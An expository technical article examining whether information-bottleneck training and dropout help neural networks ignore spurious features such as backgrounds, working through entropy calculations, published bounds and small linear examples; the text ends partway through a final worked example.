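# Information-bottleneck and dropout regularisation for learning invariant features

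## Nuisances, spurious features and the two noise methods

Regularisation is anything added to the training of a machine-learning model to make it do better on data it wasn't trained on. Information-bottleneck training and dropout are two forms of it. In a neural network (layers of simple numerical units, with adjustable weights on the connections between them), both add random noise to the values that the units pass along, so that less information about the input reaches the output. The information bottleneck was introduced in 1999 as a theory of how to summarise a signal, and dropout in 2012 as a way to stop networks from fitting a small training set too closely. Researchers later applied both to models that rely on a feature that predicts the right answer throughout the training data but stops predicting it when conditions change, although it is not obvious that noise should help with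 this problem.

### Cows, camels and three kinds of feature

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) illustrate the problem of spurious features in *Invariant Risk Minimization* with a thought experiment that many later papers borrow. Someone trains a network to tell cows from camels, using photographs in which most of the cows stand on green pasture and most of the camels in desert. The network then fails on easy pictures of cows on sandy beaches, because it has learned to label green landscapes as cows and beige ones as camels.

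(The story has hardened a little in the retelling. Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021), in *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, describe it as a network that somebody actually trained, and cite Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*. What that last paper shows is cows on alpine pasture that a recognition system classified correctly, next to cows on a beach that it missed or classified poorly. Its own dataset consists of wildlife pictures from twenty automatic cameras, a setting in which recognition carried over badly to unfamiliar places.)

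The input X is the photograph, and the label Y is the word "cow" or "camel". Lighting changes nearly every pixel of X, but it gives no information about Y if both animals appear equally often at noon and at dusk. In that case lighting is a nuisance, a factor that affects the input but is statistically independent of the label. The background is a spurious feature, one that correlates with the label in training, as grass does with "cow" in these photographs, but whose relation to the label changes later. The animal's shape is an invariant feature, because a hump means "camel" on sand, on grass or in a car park.

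An environment is one source or condition of data, such as one country's photographs, with its own joint distribution of inputs and labels (how often each combination of picture and label occurs). Arjovsky and colleagues imagine one environment in which 80% of the cows stand on pasture and a second in which 90% do. A distribution shift is any difference between the training distribution and the distribution of the data the model is later used on. Switching to photographs taken only on beaches would be a drastic shift. In *Active Learning of Robust Models*, Nishikawa-Toomey, Kirsch and colleagues (2026) use conditional independence to distinguish invariant features from spurious ones. If the invariant features are known, knowing which environment a picture came from adds no information about its label. It does add information if only the spurious features are known, because grass is stronger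 evidence of a cow in the second environment than in the first.

Nuisances and spurious features are easily confused, partly because the literature confuses them. In *Information Dropout*, Achille and Soatto (2016) define nuisance factors as not predictive of the task, then warn that flexible algorithms will fit "spurious correlations" between the nuisances and the task. Both statements can be true, because a nuisance can correlate with the task by chance in a small sample. In a set of forty photographs, for example, most of those taken at dusk may happen to show camels. Adding a thousand more from the same photographers would remove that correlation, but it would strengthen the evidence that cows stand on grass.

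### Entropy, mutual information and the bottleneck

Entropy, written H, measures uncertainty. A fair coin flip has an entropy of one bit, and so does the label Y if half the photographs show cows and half show camels. For a two-way choice with probabilities p and 1 − p, the entropy is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), which is 1 at p = 0.5 and 0 when the outcome is certain. Mutual information, I(A;B), is the amount by which knowing A reduces the uncertainty about B. It is zero exactly when A and B are independent.

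Suppose the proportion of camels that appear on sand equals the proportion of cows that appear on grass. Knowing the background then reduces the one bit of uncertainty about the animal as follows.

| What someone sees | How often it matches the animal | Uncertainty left about the label | Mutual information with the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lighting | 50% | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Background, first country | 80% | 0.72 bits | 0.28 bits |
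| Background, second country | 90% | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits |
| Shape | 100% | 0 bits | 1 bit |

Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, used these quantities to define which information in a signal is relevant. Older theory of lossy compression required an engineer to choose beforehand which distortions of a signal matter, and for something like speech nobody really knows. The paper instead defines relevant information as information about a second variable. If the goal is to recognise words, that variable is the transcript, and since a transcript has far lower entropy than the sound wave, nearly all of the recording can be discarded. If the goal is to recognise the speaker, a different part of the recording is relevant. The method compresses the signal into a limited set of codewords, the bottleneck, while keeping as much information as possible about the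 second variable.

In a neural network the squeezed version is the representation, Z: an internal variable that the network computes from X and uses to predict Y. A representation is sufficient if it keeps all the input's information about the label, and minimal if, among sufficient ones, it keeps as little else as possible. The information-bottleneck (IB) objective trades the two aims against each other by minimising

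H(Y|Z) + β I(X;Z).

The first term is the uncertainty about the label that remains after seeing Z, and the second is the amount of the input that Z retains. The weight β sets the price of each retained bit. (Tishby and colleagues attached β to the prediction term instead, so a large β in their paper means more detail, where here it means more compression.)

A small calculation shows the effect of β. Suppose each photograph consists of three bits, for shape, background and lighting, and the background matches the animal 90% of the time. Keeping all three retains about 2.47 bits of information, rather than three, because shape and background overlap. At β = 0.1 the objective is 0.25 for the whole photograph, 0.57 for the background alone and 0.10 for the shape alone. Keeping nothing gives 1, the full uncertainty about the label. The shape alone is best because it has the lowest value. It remains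 the solution as β falls towards zero, since it is both sufficient and minimal here, but its advantage over keeping everything becomes very slight. Above β = 1 the best representation is empty, because each bit retained adds more to the objective than it can remove by reducing uncertainty about the label.

This encouraging result assumes that the shape fully determines the label and takes only one bit to store. Both assumptions may not hold for real photographs, and the objective is also harder to compute for them. In 2016, Achille and Soatto knew of no algorithm that minimises it for high-dimensional continuous data in general. Their approximation limits I(X;Z) by injecting noise into a layer of the network.

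### Dropout

*Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues, 2012) introduced dropout to the field, and *Dropout* (Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues, 2014) is the standard account of it. For each training example, dropout makes a new random choice of units and sets their outputs to zero, which leaves a thinned network. It then updates the weights of that network in the usual way. The dropout rate is the probability of removing a unit, commonly one half for internal units and one fifth for inputs. (Srivastava and colleagues instead write p for the probability of keeping a unit.) A network with n units contains 2ⁿ possible thinned networks, all sharing one set of weights, and Srivastava and colleagues describe dropout as a way of averaging their predictions with little computation.

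Dropout removes units only during training, so without a correction the next layer would receive larger totals afterwards than it did in training. The main version in the 2014 paper corrects for this at test time by multiplying each unit's outgoing weights by the probability of keeping that unit. The paper also gives an equivalent version that scales up the outputs of the kept units during training. For example, a unit with output 0.8 and a dropout rate of one fifth is kept with probability 0.8, so it passes on 0.8 ÷ 0.8 = 1.0 four times in five and zero otherwise. The average is still 0.8, so the finished network needs no adjustment, but dropout changes the spread around that average. Srivastava and colleagues found that multiplying by a normally distributed random number with mean 1 works about as well as removing units, which makes it reasonable to think of dropout as noise.

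Dropout was designed to prevent overfitting. Srivastava and colleagues explain that when training data is limited, many of the relationships a large network learns come from sampling noise and would be missing from test data, even if that data came from the same distribution. They also wanted to stop units from co-adapting, where one unit is useful only because particular others correct its mistakes. Dropout removes units at random during training, so each unit has to be useful in combination with many different sets of others. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, dropout reduced a plain network's error from 1.60% to 1.35%. On the harder image set CIFAR-100, using dropout in every layer reduced the error from 43.48% to 37.20%.

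This evidence does not bear directly on the cow example. MNIST's makers shuffled it so that the training and test halves contain similar mixes of writers, and Arjovsky and colleagues single out this step because it hides differences between sources. The link between cows and grass is not an accident of sampling, since new photographs from the same fields would contain it too. A model that judges by the background would therefore pass the kind of test used to show that dropout works. The 2014 paper comes closest to addressing changing conditions in an analogy with conspiracies. One plot that needs fifty people may succeed if nothing changes and there is time to rehearse, but ten plots of five are more likely to work under changing conditions. The analogy is suggestive, but the paper's experiments do not test it.

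### Training on the average and training for invariance

Both noise methods are compared with two other ways of training. The ordinary one, empirical risk minimisation (ERM), pools all the training data and minimises the average loss, or penalty for wrong predictions. If equal numbers of photographs from the two countries are pooled, the background predicts the label correctly 85% of the time, so a model that makes any errors when classifying by shape can lower its average loss by using the background. In an example from Arjovsky and colleagues, a quantity X₁ causes Y, and Y causes X₂, with random noise at each step. In one environment X₁ and the noise in Y both have variance 10, and in the other both have variance 20. The best linear prediction of Y from both quantities puts a weight of 10/11 on X₂ in the first environment and 20/21 in the second, with almost no weight on X₁, the actual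 cause. ERM on the pooled data also relies mostly on X₂, so its error can grow without limit if a later environment sets X₂ to arbitrary values.

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), proposed in the same paper, keeps the environments separate. The goal is a representation on which the same classifier is optimal in every training environment. The background fails this requirement because the best weight on green differs between a country where it matches 80% of the time and one where it matches 90%. The shape meets it, and so does X₁, whose best weight when used alone is 1 in both environments. The larger aim is a low loss in the worst environment the model might meet, including environments absent from training. Searching over representations and classifiers together is hard, so the practical version, IRMv1, multiplies the model's output by a dummy factor fixed at 1 and adds a penalty wherever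 changing that factor would lower some environment's loss. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* shows that the practical, linear form can miss the invariance on very simple problems and do worse than ERM. IRM also requires knowing which environment each training example came from, information that neither β nor the dropout rate uses.

### A test with colored digits

It is hard to tell which feature a model has used to classify photographs of animals, so researchers often plant a feature in the data themselves. The best-known test of this kind is Colored MNIST, from the IRM paper, whose images contain only a digit's outline and its color. An appendix to *When is invariance useful in an Out-of-Distribution Generalization problem?* (2020) describes how to make them. Digits from 0 to 4 get one label and digits from 5 to 9 the other. The experimenter flips that label with a fixed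 probability, then colors the digit red or green to match the resulting label, but with a second probability uses the wrong color.

The second probability changes between training and testing. In training it is one in ten, so color agrees with the label nine times in ten. In testing it is nine in ten, so a model that relies on color is wrong nine times in ten, far worse than guessing, while a model that relies on the outline does as well as before. Color stands in for the grass and the outline for the animal.

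The first probability affects how well the outline predicts the label. If the experimenter never flips a label, the outline determines it completely, and Ahuja and colleagues call such invariant features fully informative. They think most datasets with human-made labels are of this type. If the experimenter flips a quarter of the labels, the outline predicts the label correctly only three times in four, and color adds information. The invariant feature is then only partially informative, and in training it predicts the label less well than color does.

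Both noise methods remove information. Removing information about lighting is useful because lighting doesn't help predict the label. Color and grass do help in the training data, so they count as relevant in the sense of Tishby and colleagues, which means informative about Y under whatever joint distribution is available. In *Examining and Combating Spurious Features under Distribution Shift*, Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2021) define robust features as the minimal sufficient ones under an ideal distribution, which would include cows in deserts and camels on green pasture, but they add that nobody has access to that distribution in practice. The noise methods have only the training photographs to work with, which leaves open what determines the information they remove.

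## Why adding noise should remove nuisances

Nobody can compute the bottleneck objective exactly for photographs, so researchers train networks with a substitute that uses noise. The claim that this noise removes nuisances depends on a separate proof. The proof is short and correct, but one of its steps fails for spurious features.

### From a constraint to a loss

In *Information Dropout*, Achille and Soatto start from a constrained problem. The representation Z depends on the label only through the input, so it can't contain information about Y that X lacks. Among all such representations, they look for the one with the smallest I(X;Z) that satisfies H(Y|Z) = H(Y|X). This equation is sufficiency written in entropies. A constraint that must hold exactly is awkward to train a network on, and the objective H(Y|Z) + β I(X;Z) replaces it with a price. As β falls towards zero, the solution returns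 to the minimal sufficient representation. (For continuous inputs the link is looser. *Minimal Achievable Sufficient Statistic Learning* (2019) points out that the theorem behind it then holds in only one direction, and concludes that minimising the objective has "no formal connection" to finding minimal sufficient statistics.)

Without noise, the information bottleneck's penalty on I(X;Z) is often meaningless. A unit that computes a real number from a continuous input can store that input to unlimited precision, so I(X;Z) is typically infinite and stays infinite under small changes to the weights. Noise limits the precision and makes I(X;Z) finite.

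Noise can also lower the objective when all the quantities involved are finite. Achille and Soatto mention the task of guessing a random bit from an unreliable observation of it, but give no numbers. Suppose the observation matches the bit nine times in ten and β is 0.531. Copying the observation leaves 0.469 bits of uncertainty and keeps one bit, for a total of 0.469 + 0.531 × 1 = 1. Keeping nothing also gives 1, and the only other noiseless choice is to copy the observation with the names of its two values swapped, which changes nothing. If the copy is instead flipped at random one time in ten, it matches the original bit 82% of the time, which leaves 0.680 bits of uncertainty, and it keeps only 0.531 bits of the observation. The total is then 0.680 + 0.531 × 0.531 = 0.96, which is lower than any noiseless choice gives.

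What remains is to compute I(X;Z), and for this we need one more quantity. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(p || q), measures how far a distribution p lies from another distribution q. It is the average of log(p/q) over values drawn from p, and it is zero if the two are the same and positive otherwise. Mutual information is an average of such divergences:

I(X;Z) = average over inputs of KL(p(z|x) || p(z)).

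Here p(z|x) is the distribution of Z for one photograph, where Z varies because of the noise, and p(z) is the distribution of Z over all photographs. If every photograph produced the same distribution, the two would be the same and Z would carry no information about the photograph. The designer of the network chooses the noise, so p(z|x) is easy to calculate, but p(z) is hard to calculate because it requires an average over every photograph that might occur.

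Alemi, Fischer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck*, replace p(z) with some simple distribution q(z). (They write r(z) for it.) This replacement can make the price too high but never too low. For any x and z,

log [p(z|x) / q(z)] = log [p(z|x) / p(z)] + log [p(z) / q(z)],

and averaging both sides gives

average of KL(p(z|x) || q(z)) = I(X;Z) + KL(p(z) || q(z)).

The last term can't be negative, so the left side is an upper bound on I(X;Z), and the last term is the size of the error. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Rethinking the Information Bottleneck* that the bound is exact only if q(z) matches the true overall distribution of Z. Suppose Z is a perfect copy of the animal's shape, half the photographs show cows and half show camels, but q assigns 90% to "cow" and 10% to "camel". The true mutual information is 1 bit, but the bound is 1.74 bits. The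 extra 0.74 bits come from the poor choice of q.

The same substitution works on the other half of the objective. A network doesn't have the true probability of each label given Z, only its own estimate q(y|z). The average of −log q(y|z) is the cross-entropy, the usual loss for training classifiers, and it exceeds H(Y|Z) by another divergence. Together the two substitutions give a loss for a single training example:

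−log q(y|z) + β KL(p(z|x) || q(z)),

averaged over the noise in z. This is the loss of the variational information bottleneck, or VIB. Averaged over the whole data distribution, it is an upper bound on the bottleneck objective, so pushing it down also limits the objective.

The VIB network outputs a mean m and a spread s for each coordinate of Z, then computes z as m plus s times a standard normal random number. Because that random number doesn't depend on the weights, the usual gradient methods still work. If q is also a standard normal distribution, the penalty for each coordinate is ½(m² + s² − 1 − ln s²) nats. Nats are the unit that goes with natural logarithms, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. A coordinate with m = 0 and s = 1 for every photograph has zero penalty and carries no information about the photograph. One with m = 2 and s = ½ has a penalty of 2.32 nats, or about 3.3 bits. The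 penalty grows as m moves away from 0 and as s shrinks below 1.

Alemi and colleagues found that this works as a regulariser. On MNIST, VIB had an error of 1.13%, compared with 1.38% for the same kind of network without regularisation and 1.34% with dropout. The error rose sharply once β passed about 0.01, where the retained information fell below the 3.3 bits needed to identify one of ten digits. On ImageNet, a set of about a million photographs in 1,000 classes, they applied the method to features from a pretrained network. With about 45 bits per image, it classified 80.12% correctly, compared with 78.75% for a version without the noise. Like the dropout results, these accuracies were measured on test images from the same collections as the training images, so they don't measure reliance on spurious features.

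They also point out that VIB can find irrelevant parts of the input, such as lighting, automatically, whereas an earlier technique, the variational fair autoencoder, required the user to specify what to ignore. The drawback is that the user can't tell VIB to ignore a particular feature, such as grass.

### Noise that the network adjusts

Information dropout applies the same reasoning to multiplication. A layer first computes its outputs f(x) as usual, then multiplies each one by a random number:

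z = ε · f(x).

In the main version ε is log-normal, meaning that its logarithm is normally distributed, here with mean 0 and standard deviation α(x). The network computes α(x) from the input, so it can add little noise to one part of a picture and a lot to another. In Achille and Soatto's pictures of digits among clutter, it learned to do roughly that. Ordinary dropout is a special case in which ε is either zero, with a probability equal to the dropout rate, or a fixed value that brings its average to 1. It uses the same noise level for every input, and its loss has no penalty for information.

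The charge itself is simple for ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Multiplying everything in a ReLU network by a constant doesn't change its final answer, so Achille and Soatto wanted a price that ignores scale too. They chose a q(z) under which log z is equally likely to fall anywhere. The calculation then takes three lines:

1. Taking logarithms gives log z = log f(x) + log ε, a normal distribution centred on log f(x) with standard deviation α(x).
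2. Compared with a flat distribution, the position of the centre makes no difference. The divergence is therefore minus the entropy of log ε, plus a constant.
3. The entropy of a normal distribution is log α plus a constant, so KL(p(z|x) || q(z)) = −log α(x) + constant.

Halving α raises the penalty from −log α to −log α + log 2. The increase is 0.69 nats, or exactly one bit, for each unit and each input, whatever α was before. With half the spread, the next layer can distinguish twice as many values of log z, which is equivalent to giving the output one more binary digit.

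With the signs the right way round, the loss to minimise is the average over training examples of

−log p(y|z) − β log α(x),

with the last term added up over units. (The 2016 paper prints both terms with the opposite sign, which is correct for a quantity to maximise. Minimising it as printed would favor wrong answers and no noise.) Take β = 0.1. Halving α for one unit then adds 0.069 to the loss, so it is worthwhile only if the prediction improves by more than that, for example if the probability of the right label rises from 0.50 to above 0.54. Greater precision about lighting never brings such an improvement, so training should raise the noise on units that track lighting. Greater precision about grass does bring one in the training data, unless the network already has the animal's shape. The values of β in the paper's experiments are on a different scale, because there the authors divide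 the charge by the number of training examples. With 50,000 images and β = 1, halving α costs only about 0.000014 nats.

The flat distribution has infinite total probability, so it isn't a proper probability distribution and the constant is arbitrary. The penalty therefore tracks changes in information but not the total, and it is no longer a true upper bound on I(X;Z). The term −log α also falls without limit as α grows. Achille and Soatto cap α at 0.7 because they found that too much noise hurts performance on new data. At the cap, the noise has a variance of about 1, the same as ordinary dropout with a rate of one half.

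Multiplying by log-normal noise can't hide whether a ReLU unit is on or off, because zero stays at zero and a positive activation never becomes zero. If a unit turns on only for grass, and half the photographs contain grass, it passes on a full bit about the background however large α becomes. The paper derives a separate constant penalty for units at zero, but leaves that case out of the loss for simplicity. Ordinary dropout does hide some of this information, because a zero may mean either that there is no grass or that dropout removed the unit. At a dropout rate of one half, a single grass unit passes on only 0.31 bits, but five units that all respond to grass together pass on 0.90 bits, and ordinary dropout doesn't penalise the network for making those copies. How much information noise removes therefore depends on how the network arranges its features as well as on the noise level.

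### The bound on nuisances

So far the argument explains how noise can limit the total amount of information. It doesn't explain which information goes. Achille and Soatto (2017), in *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations*, supply the missing step. Let N be a nuisance, so that N affects the photograph but I(Y;N) = 0. Let Z be a sufficient representation that depends on N only through the photograph. Then

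I(Z;N) ≤ I(Z;X) − I(X;Y).

The right side is the information Z keeps about the input minus the information the input holds about the label. If this surplus is zero, Z carries no information about lighting, camera angle or any other nuisance, including those nobody thought of. The proof has four steps.

1. Z comes from X alone, so it can't carry more information about Y and N together than it carries about X. This is the data-processing inequality, and it gives I(Z;Y,N) ≤ I(Z;X).
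2. The left side splits into I(Z;N) + I(Z;Y|N), where the second part is what Z adds about the label for someone who already knows N. Rearranging gives I(Z;N) ≤ I(Z;X) − I(Z;Y|N).
3. *This step needs N to be independent of Y.* By definition, I(Z;Y|N) = H(Y|N) − H(Y|Z,N). Independence makes H(Y|N) equal to H(Y), since knowing the lighting doesn't reduce the uncertainty about the animal. Learning N on top of Z can't add uncertainty, so H(Y|Z,N) is at most H(Y|Z). Together these give I(Z;Y|N) ≥ H(Y) − H(Y|Z) = I(Z;Y).
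4. Z is sufficient, so I(Z;Y) = I(X;Y). Substituting this into step 2 gives the bound.

The bound is also nearly tight. Achille and Soatto show that for some nuisance the two sides differ by at most H(Y|X), which is zero if the photograph determines the label. So under their conditions, a sufficient representation is as insensitive to nuisances as possible exactly when it is minimal. They extend this to a noisy step between two layers, such as dropout. If the step reduces the information that gets through and the later layer is still sufficient, the bound for the later layer is tighter. Noise alone isn't enough, because it could destroy the information about the animal instead.

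In one illustration, they trained a classifier to recognise 40 attributes in photographs of faces, then trained a second network to redraw each face from the classifier's representation. As β rose, the redrawn faces kept their hair colour, sex and expression, but their backgrounds and hairstyles changed. We would expect this from the bound, as long as background and hairstyle carry little information about the attributes.

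Real networks may keep a large surplus. The ImageNet model above kept about 45 bits per image, and naming one of 1,000 classes takes at most 10. Such estimates have problems, but even if we take this one at face value, the bound allows about 35 bits of nuisance information, which is plenty for lighting, viewpoint and much of the scenery. *Discovery and Separation of Features for Invariant Representation Learning* (2019) accepts that the objective is enough in theory but calls it hard to optimise, because the encoder has to separate the factors well enough for compression to remove only the nuisances. The paper therefore adds a second representation to hold the nuisances.

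### Two bits that agree

What happens to the bound if N isn't independent of the label? The smallest useful example has an input of two bits, X = (Y,N), where Y is the label and N is the background. Each is 0 or 1 equally often. The representation keeps either both bits or only Y. The photograph determines the label, so I(X;Y) is 1 bit throughout. (This example and its arithmetic are not from Achille and Soatto's papers, but they follow directly from the definitions.)

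| How often Y and N agree | What Z keeps | I(Z;X) | Surplus, I(Z;X) − I(X;Y) | I(Z;N) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (independent) | Both bits | 2 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| 50% (independent) | Y only | 1 bit | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| 90% | Both bits | 1.47 bits | 0.47 bits | 1 bit |
| 90% | Y only | 1 bit | 0 bits | 0.53 bits |

In the top two rows N is a nuisance and the bound holds exactly. In the bottom two rows N is correlated with the label, as a spurious feature is in training. Z = Y is still sufficient and minimal, so the bound would give zero, but Z carries 0.53 bits about the background because anyone who knows that a photograph shows a cow can guess that it also shows grass and be right nine times in ten.

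It is possible to repair step 3. If N and Y are correlated, H(Y|N) is smaller than H(Y) by exactly I(Y;N), and carrying this difference through the proof gives

I(Z;N) ≤ I(Z;X) − I(X;Y) + I(Y;N).

The extra term is 0.53 bits in the bottom two rows and accounts for the whole difference. Compression can't remove it without also removing information about the label. If the photograph determines the label, any sufficient representation does too, so it must carry at least I(Y;N) bits about any N that correlates with the label. An extreme value of β would remove the information about the background, but it would also remove the information about cows.

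The 0.53 bits aren't necessarily harmful, because Z = Y keeps only the invariant feature and is the representation we want. The bound fails here, but compression still picks the right feature. The example shows that low information about N is not the same as good behavior after a shift, and that the theorem doesn't connect the two when N is spurious.

Achille and Soatto also prove that we can always write the input as a function of the label and some variable independent of the label, but that variable may not be the one we care about. In the 90% case, it is *whether the background matches the animal*. That variable has 0.47 bits of entropy, and Z = Y discards it completely, as the theorem requires. The theorem doesn't apply to the background itself, which is not independent of the label.

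In a list of questions and answers at the end of the 2017 paper, Achille and Soatto consider a weaker definition of a nuisance, which only requires that N add no information about the label once the photograph is known. Grass would meet this definition, but so would everything else, including the cow's shape, whenever the photograph determines the label. They reject the definition for that reason.

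Later papers have not always distinguished the two ideas. *Is the Information Bottleneck Robust Enough?* (2025) proves the same inequality for the part of the data that "does not contribute to" the label, and adds in brackets that this part is independent of the label. Grass does not contribute to an animal being a cow, but it is not independent of the label in the photographs. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) is more careful. It studies networks that predict a label through human-named concepts, and it divides nuisances into those that are independent of the label and those that, together with the concepts, help describe it. The paper notes that models trained to predict the label have a reason to keep the second kind.

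### What survives without independence

Part of the argument does carry over to spurious features. Zhang and colleagues split the retained information into a part about the label's group and a part about differences within that group. If each label is its own group, the split is

I(Z;X) = I(Z;Y) + I(Z;X|Y).

They then apply the data-processing inequality within each group, which gives I(Z;N|Y) ≤ I(Z;X|Y). This version requires only that, within each group, N affects Z through the input alone, so N doesn't have to be independent of Y. For a sufficient representation, the right side is the same surplus as before. So if the surplus is zero, Z carries no information about the background among photographs of cows or among photographs of camels. In the 90% example, reducing Z from both bits to Y alone removes 0.47 bits about the background, which is the part that the label doesn't predict.

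Zhang and colleagues add a second KL term to the loss, with a separate q(z) for each group, to penalise this leftover information directly. They say the information can be interpreted as a nuisance but doesn't have to be, since differences within a group aren't always nuisances. Their method also doesn't address correlation between groups, such as the association of cows with grass.

Zero surplus isn't always possible either. When the invariant feature only partly predicts the label, as in Colored MNIST with flipped labels, even a minimal sufficient representation has to keep color. Compression with a small β won't remove a feature that sufficiency requires.

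The argument can fail completely even when the photograph fully determines the label. If the two bits always agree in training, so that every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand, then Z = Y and Z = N each keep one bit and leave no uncertainty about the label. They therefore score the same on the bottleneck objective at every β, even though Z = N would misclassify a cow on a beach as a camel and Z = Y would not.

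Zhou and colleagues prove a general result that explains why 90% and 100% agreement differ so much. They assume that the training distribution differs from the ideal one only in how often each input occurs, not in the probability of a label given the input. If every input that occurs under the ideal distribution also occurs in training, the minimal sufficient features are the same under both. With 90% agreement, some cows appear on sand, which is enough to ensure that the background adds no information about the label once the shape is known. With 100% agreement, no cows appear on sand, and the minimal sufficient features from training may be spurious. The result applies to exact solutions under the full training distribution, so it doesn't guarantee that a network will learn the right feature from a handful of cows on sand.

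Achille and Soatto remark that they never explicitly assume that test data has the same distribution as training data. They assume sufficiency instead, and accept that it may be unattainable if the test distribution is entirely different. That is reasonable, but whether Z is sufficient then depends on the distribution: Z = N is sufficient in a training set with perfect agreement and useless on the beach. Jeong, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Multiple Reliability Measures via Nuisance-extended Information Bottleneck*, say more directly that the standard objective presumes that future inputs come from the training distribution. They argue that Z should keep *every* signal that correlates with the label, rather than be minimal, because nobody knows in advance which signals a later shift will destroy. If the shift removes the grass, a network that kept both features can still use the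 hump, although it also needs a classifier that doesn't let the grass feature outweigh the hump when a cow appears on sand.

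## What dropout penalises in theory

Unlike information dropout, ordinary dropout applies the same noise to every unit, whether it responds to lighting, grass or the animal's shape. It still changes what a model learns, because predicting well with some inputs missing requires different weights. In a linear model, we can calculate the change exactly.

### The penalty in a linear model

Suppose a model predicts y as a weighted sum of features, Σ_j w_j x_j, and is trained to minimise squared error. Dropout at rate δ multiplies each feature by a random factor ξ_j, which is 0 with probability δ and 1/(1 − δ) otherwise.

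1. The average of ξ_j is 1 and the average of its square is 1/(1 − δ), so its variance is 1/(1 − δ) − 1 = δ/(1 − δ).
2. For one training example, the noisy prediction Σ w_j x_j ξ_j averages to the ordinary prediction. The factors are independent, so its variance is δ/(1 − δ) · Σ w_j² x_j².
3. The average squared error of a noisy prediction is the squared error of its average plus its variance.

Averaged over the data, dropout training therefore minimises

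E[(y − Σ w_j x_j)²] + δ/(1 − δ) · Σ w_j² E[x_j²].

The second term is the penalty. Its factor δ/(1 − δ) is 0.25 at a dropout rate of 0.2, 1 at 0.5 and 9 at 0.9. Ridge regression also penalises squared weights but leaves out E[x_j²], so its penalty, unlike dropout's, depends on the scale of each feature. Multiplying every greenness measurement by ten lets the weight shrink tenfold without changing the predictions. The dropout penalty then stays the same, while the ridge penalty on that weight falls to a hundredth of what it was.

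The label doesn't appear in the penalty, so the penalty on a given weight on grass is the same whether grass predicts the animal perfectly or not at all. Only the first term rewards useful features, and it also rewards grass in the training photographs.

Because the weights are squared, the dropout penalty is smaller when evidence is spread over many features. With δ = 0.5 and E[x_j²] = 1, a single feature with a weight of 1 has a penalty of 1. Ten copies of that feature with a weight of 0.1 each produce the same prediction, but their total penalty is only 10 × 0.01 = 0.1, since losing one of them barely changes the prediction.

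### Rare features and confident predictions

Wager, Wang and Liang (2013), in *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization*, derived the corresponding penalty for logistic regression, where the model outputs a probability p for one of two labels. Their approximation, summed over examples i and features j, is

½ · δ/(1 − δ) · Σ p_i(1 − p_i) x_ij² w_j².

The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 for an even guess and about 0.01 for a prediction with 99% confidence, so dropout penalises a weight about 25 times less where the model is confident. Examples where a feature is zero add nothing to the penalty on its weight. Dropout therefore lets a rare feature have a large weight if the model is confident whenever that feature is present.

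In one simulation, 50 rare features, each active 4% of the time, held all the information about the label, while 1,000 other features were always active and uninformative. With 75 training examples, a model trained with dropout correctly classified 73% of the test cases that had an active rare feature, compared with 66% for a model trained with a ridge-type penalty. Over all test cases, the gap was smaller, at 55% to 53%, because most cases had little signal.

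The 1,000 uninformative features are nuisances in the strict sense, so the simulation doesn't test spurious features. Dropout would penalise a rare spurious feature as lightly as a rare invariant one. For example, a photographer's logo that appears in 4% of the pictures, always next to a camel, would support confident predictions for that photographer's pictures but not for anyone else's. Since the penalty doesn't use labels, Wager and colleagues could estimate it from unlabelled film reviews as well, which improved their sentiment classifier. But more unlabelled pictures from the same photographer wouldn't reveal that the logo is spurious.

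### The worst case that dropout prepares for

Setting features to zero at random looks like an arbitrary way to prepare for new conditions. Blanchet, Kang and colleagues (2020), in *Dropout Training is Distributionally Robust Optimal*, prove that it is the best preparation for one class of changes. They describe a game in which a statistician chooses the weights and an opponent, called nature, chooses how to distort the features. Nature multiplies each feature by a random factor with three properties:

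- it lies between 0 and 1/(1 − δ);
- its average is 1;
- it is independent of the label, the features and the other factors.

For linear regression, logistic regression and related models, dropout noise is the most damaging noise that an adversary can choose, whatever the weights are. Dropout training is therefore minimax optimal, meaning that it minimises the worst-case average loss.

The proof requires the loss to be convex in each factor, meaning that its graph curves upward. Moving probability from the middle of the range to the ends, without changing the average, therefore cannot lower the average loss. The ends are 0 and 1/(1 − δ), and an average of 1 requires them to have probabilities δ and 1 − δ. With squared loss, the bound ξ ≤ 1/(1 − δ) implies ξ² ≤ ξ/(1 − δ), so the average of ξ² is at most 1/(1 − δ), the value that dropout reaches.

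The average loss on any distribution nature can produce from the training data is therefore at most the dropout training loss. This bound covers sensors that fail independently, words that go missing at random and measurement errors proportional to the quantity measured, as long as the factors stay within the range and average 1. It doesn't generally cover new data from the original source, because distorting existing examples can't produce every new one. Blanchet and colleagues therefore choose δ by a separate argument about overfitting, and their recommended rate shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of examples.

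A reversed correlation isn't covered either, which follows from the conditions on the noise. Since ξ_j has an average of 1 and is independent of everything else,

E[y · x_j ξ_j] = E[y x_j] · E[ξ_j] = E[y x_j].

Every allowed distortion leaves the average product of a feature and the label at its training value. If grass and cows have a positive average product in training, it therefore cannot become negative, or even zero, as it would if grass stopped predicting the animal. The noise can weaken the correlation by making the feature more variable, but at δ = 0.5 a correlation of 0.9 can fall no lower than 0.64.

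### One invariant feature against ten copies

A small example shows how much the difference can matter. It isn't taken from the papers discussed here, but its arithmetic follows from the linear penalty, and the general formula in Blanchet and colleagues gives the same weights. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One invariant feature always equals y. There are also k identical copies of a spurious feature s, which is +1 or −1 and agrees with y in 95% of cases (a correlation of 0.9). The copies represent the many pixels or units that might all register the same grass.

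Let a be the weight on the invariant feature, b the total weight on the copies and λ = δ/(1 − δ). Spreading b evenly costs λb²/k, so training minimises

(1 − a)² − 1.8(1 − a)b + b² + λ(a² + b²/k).

Setting both derivatives to zero gives (1 + λ)a + 0.9b = 1 and 0.9a + (1 + λ/k)b = 0.9. The last column of the table shows what happens if s later becomes the opposite of y in every case.

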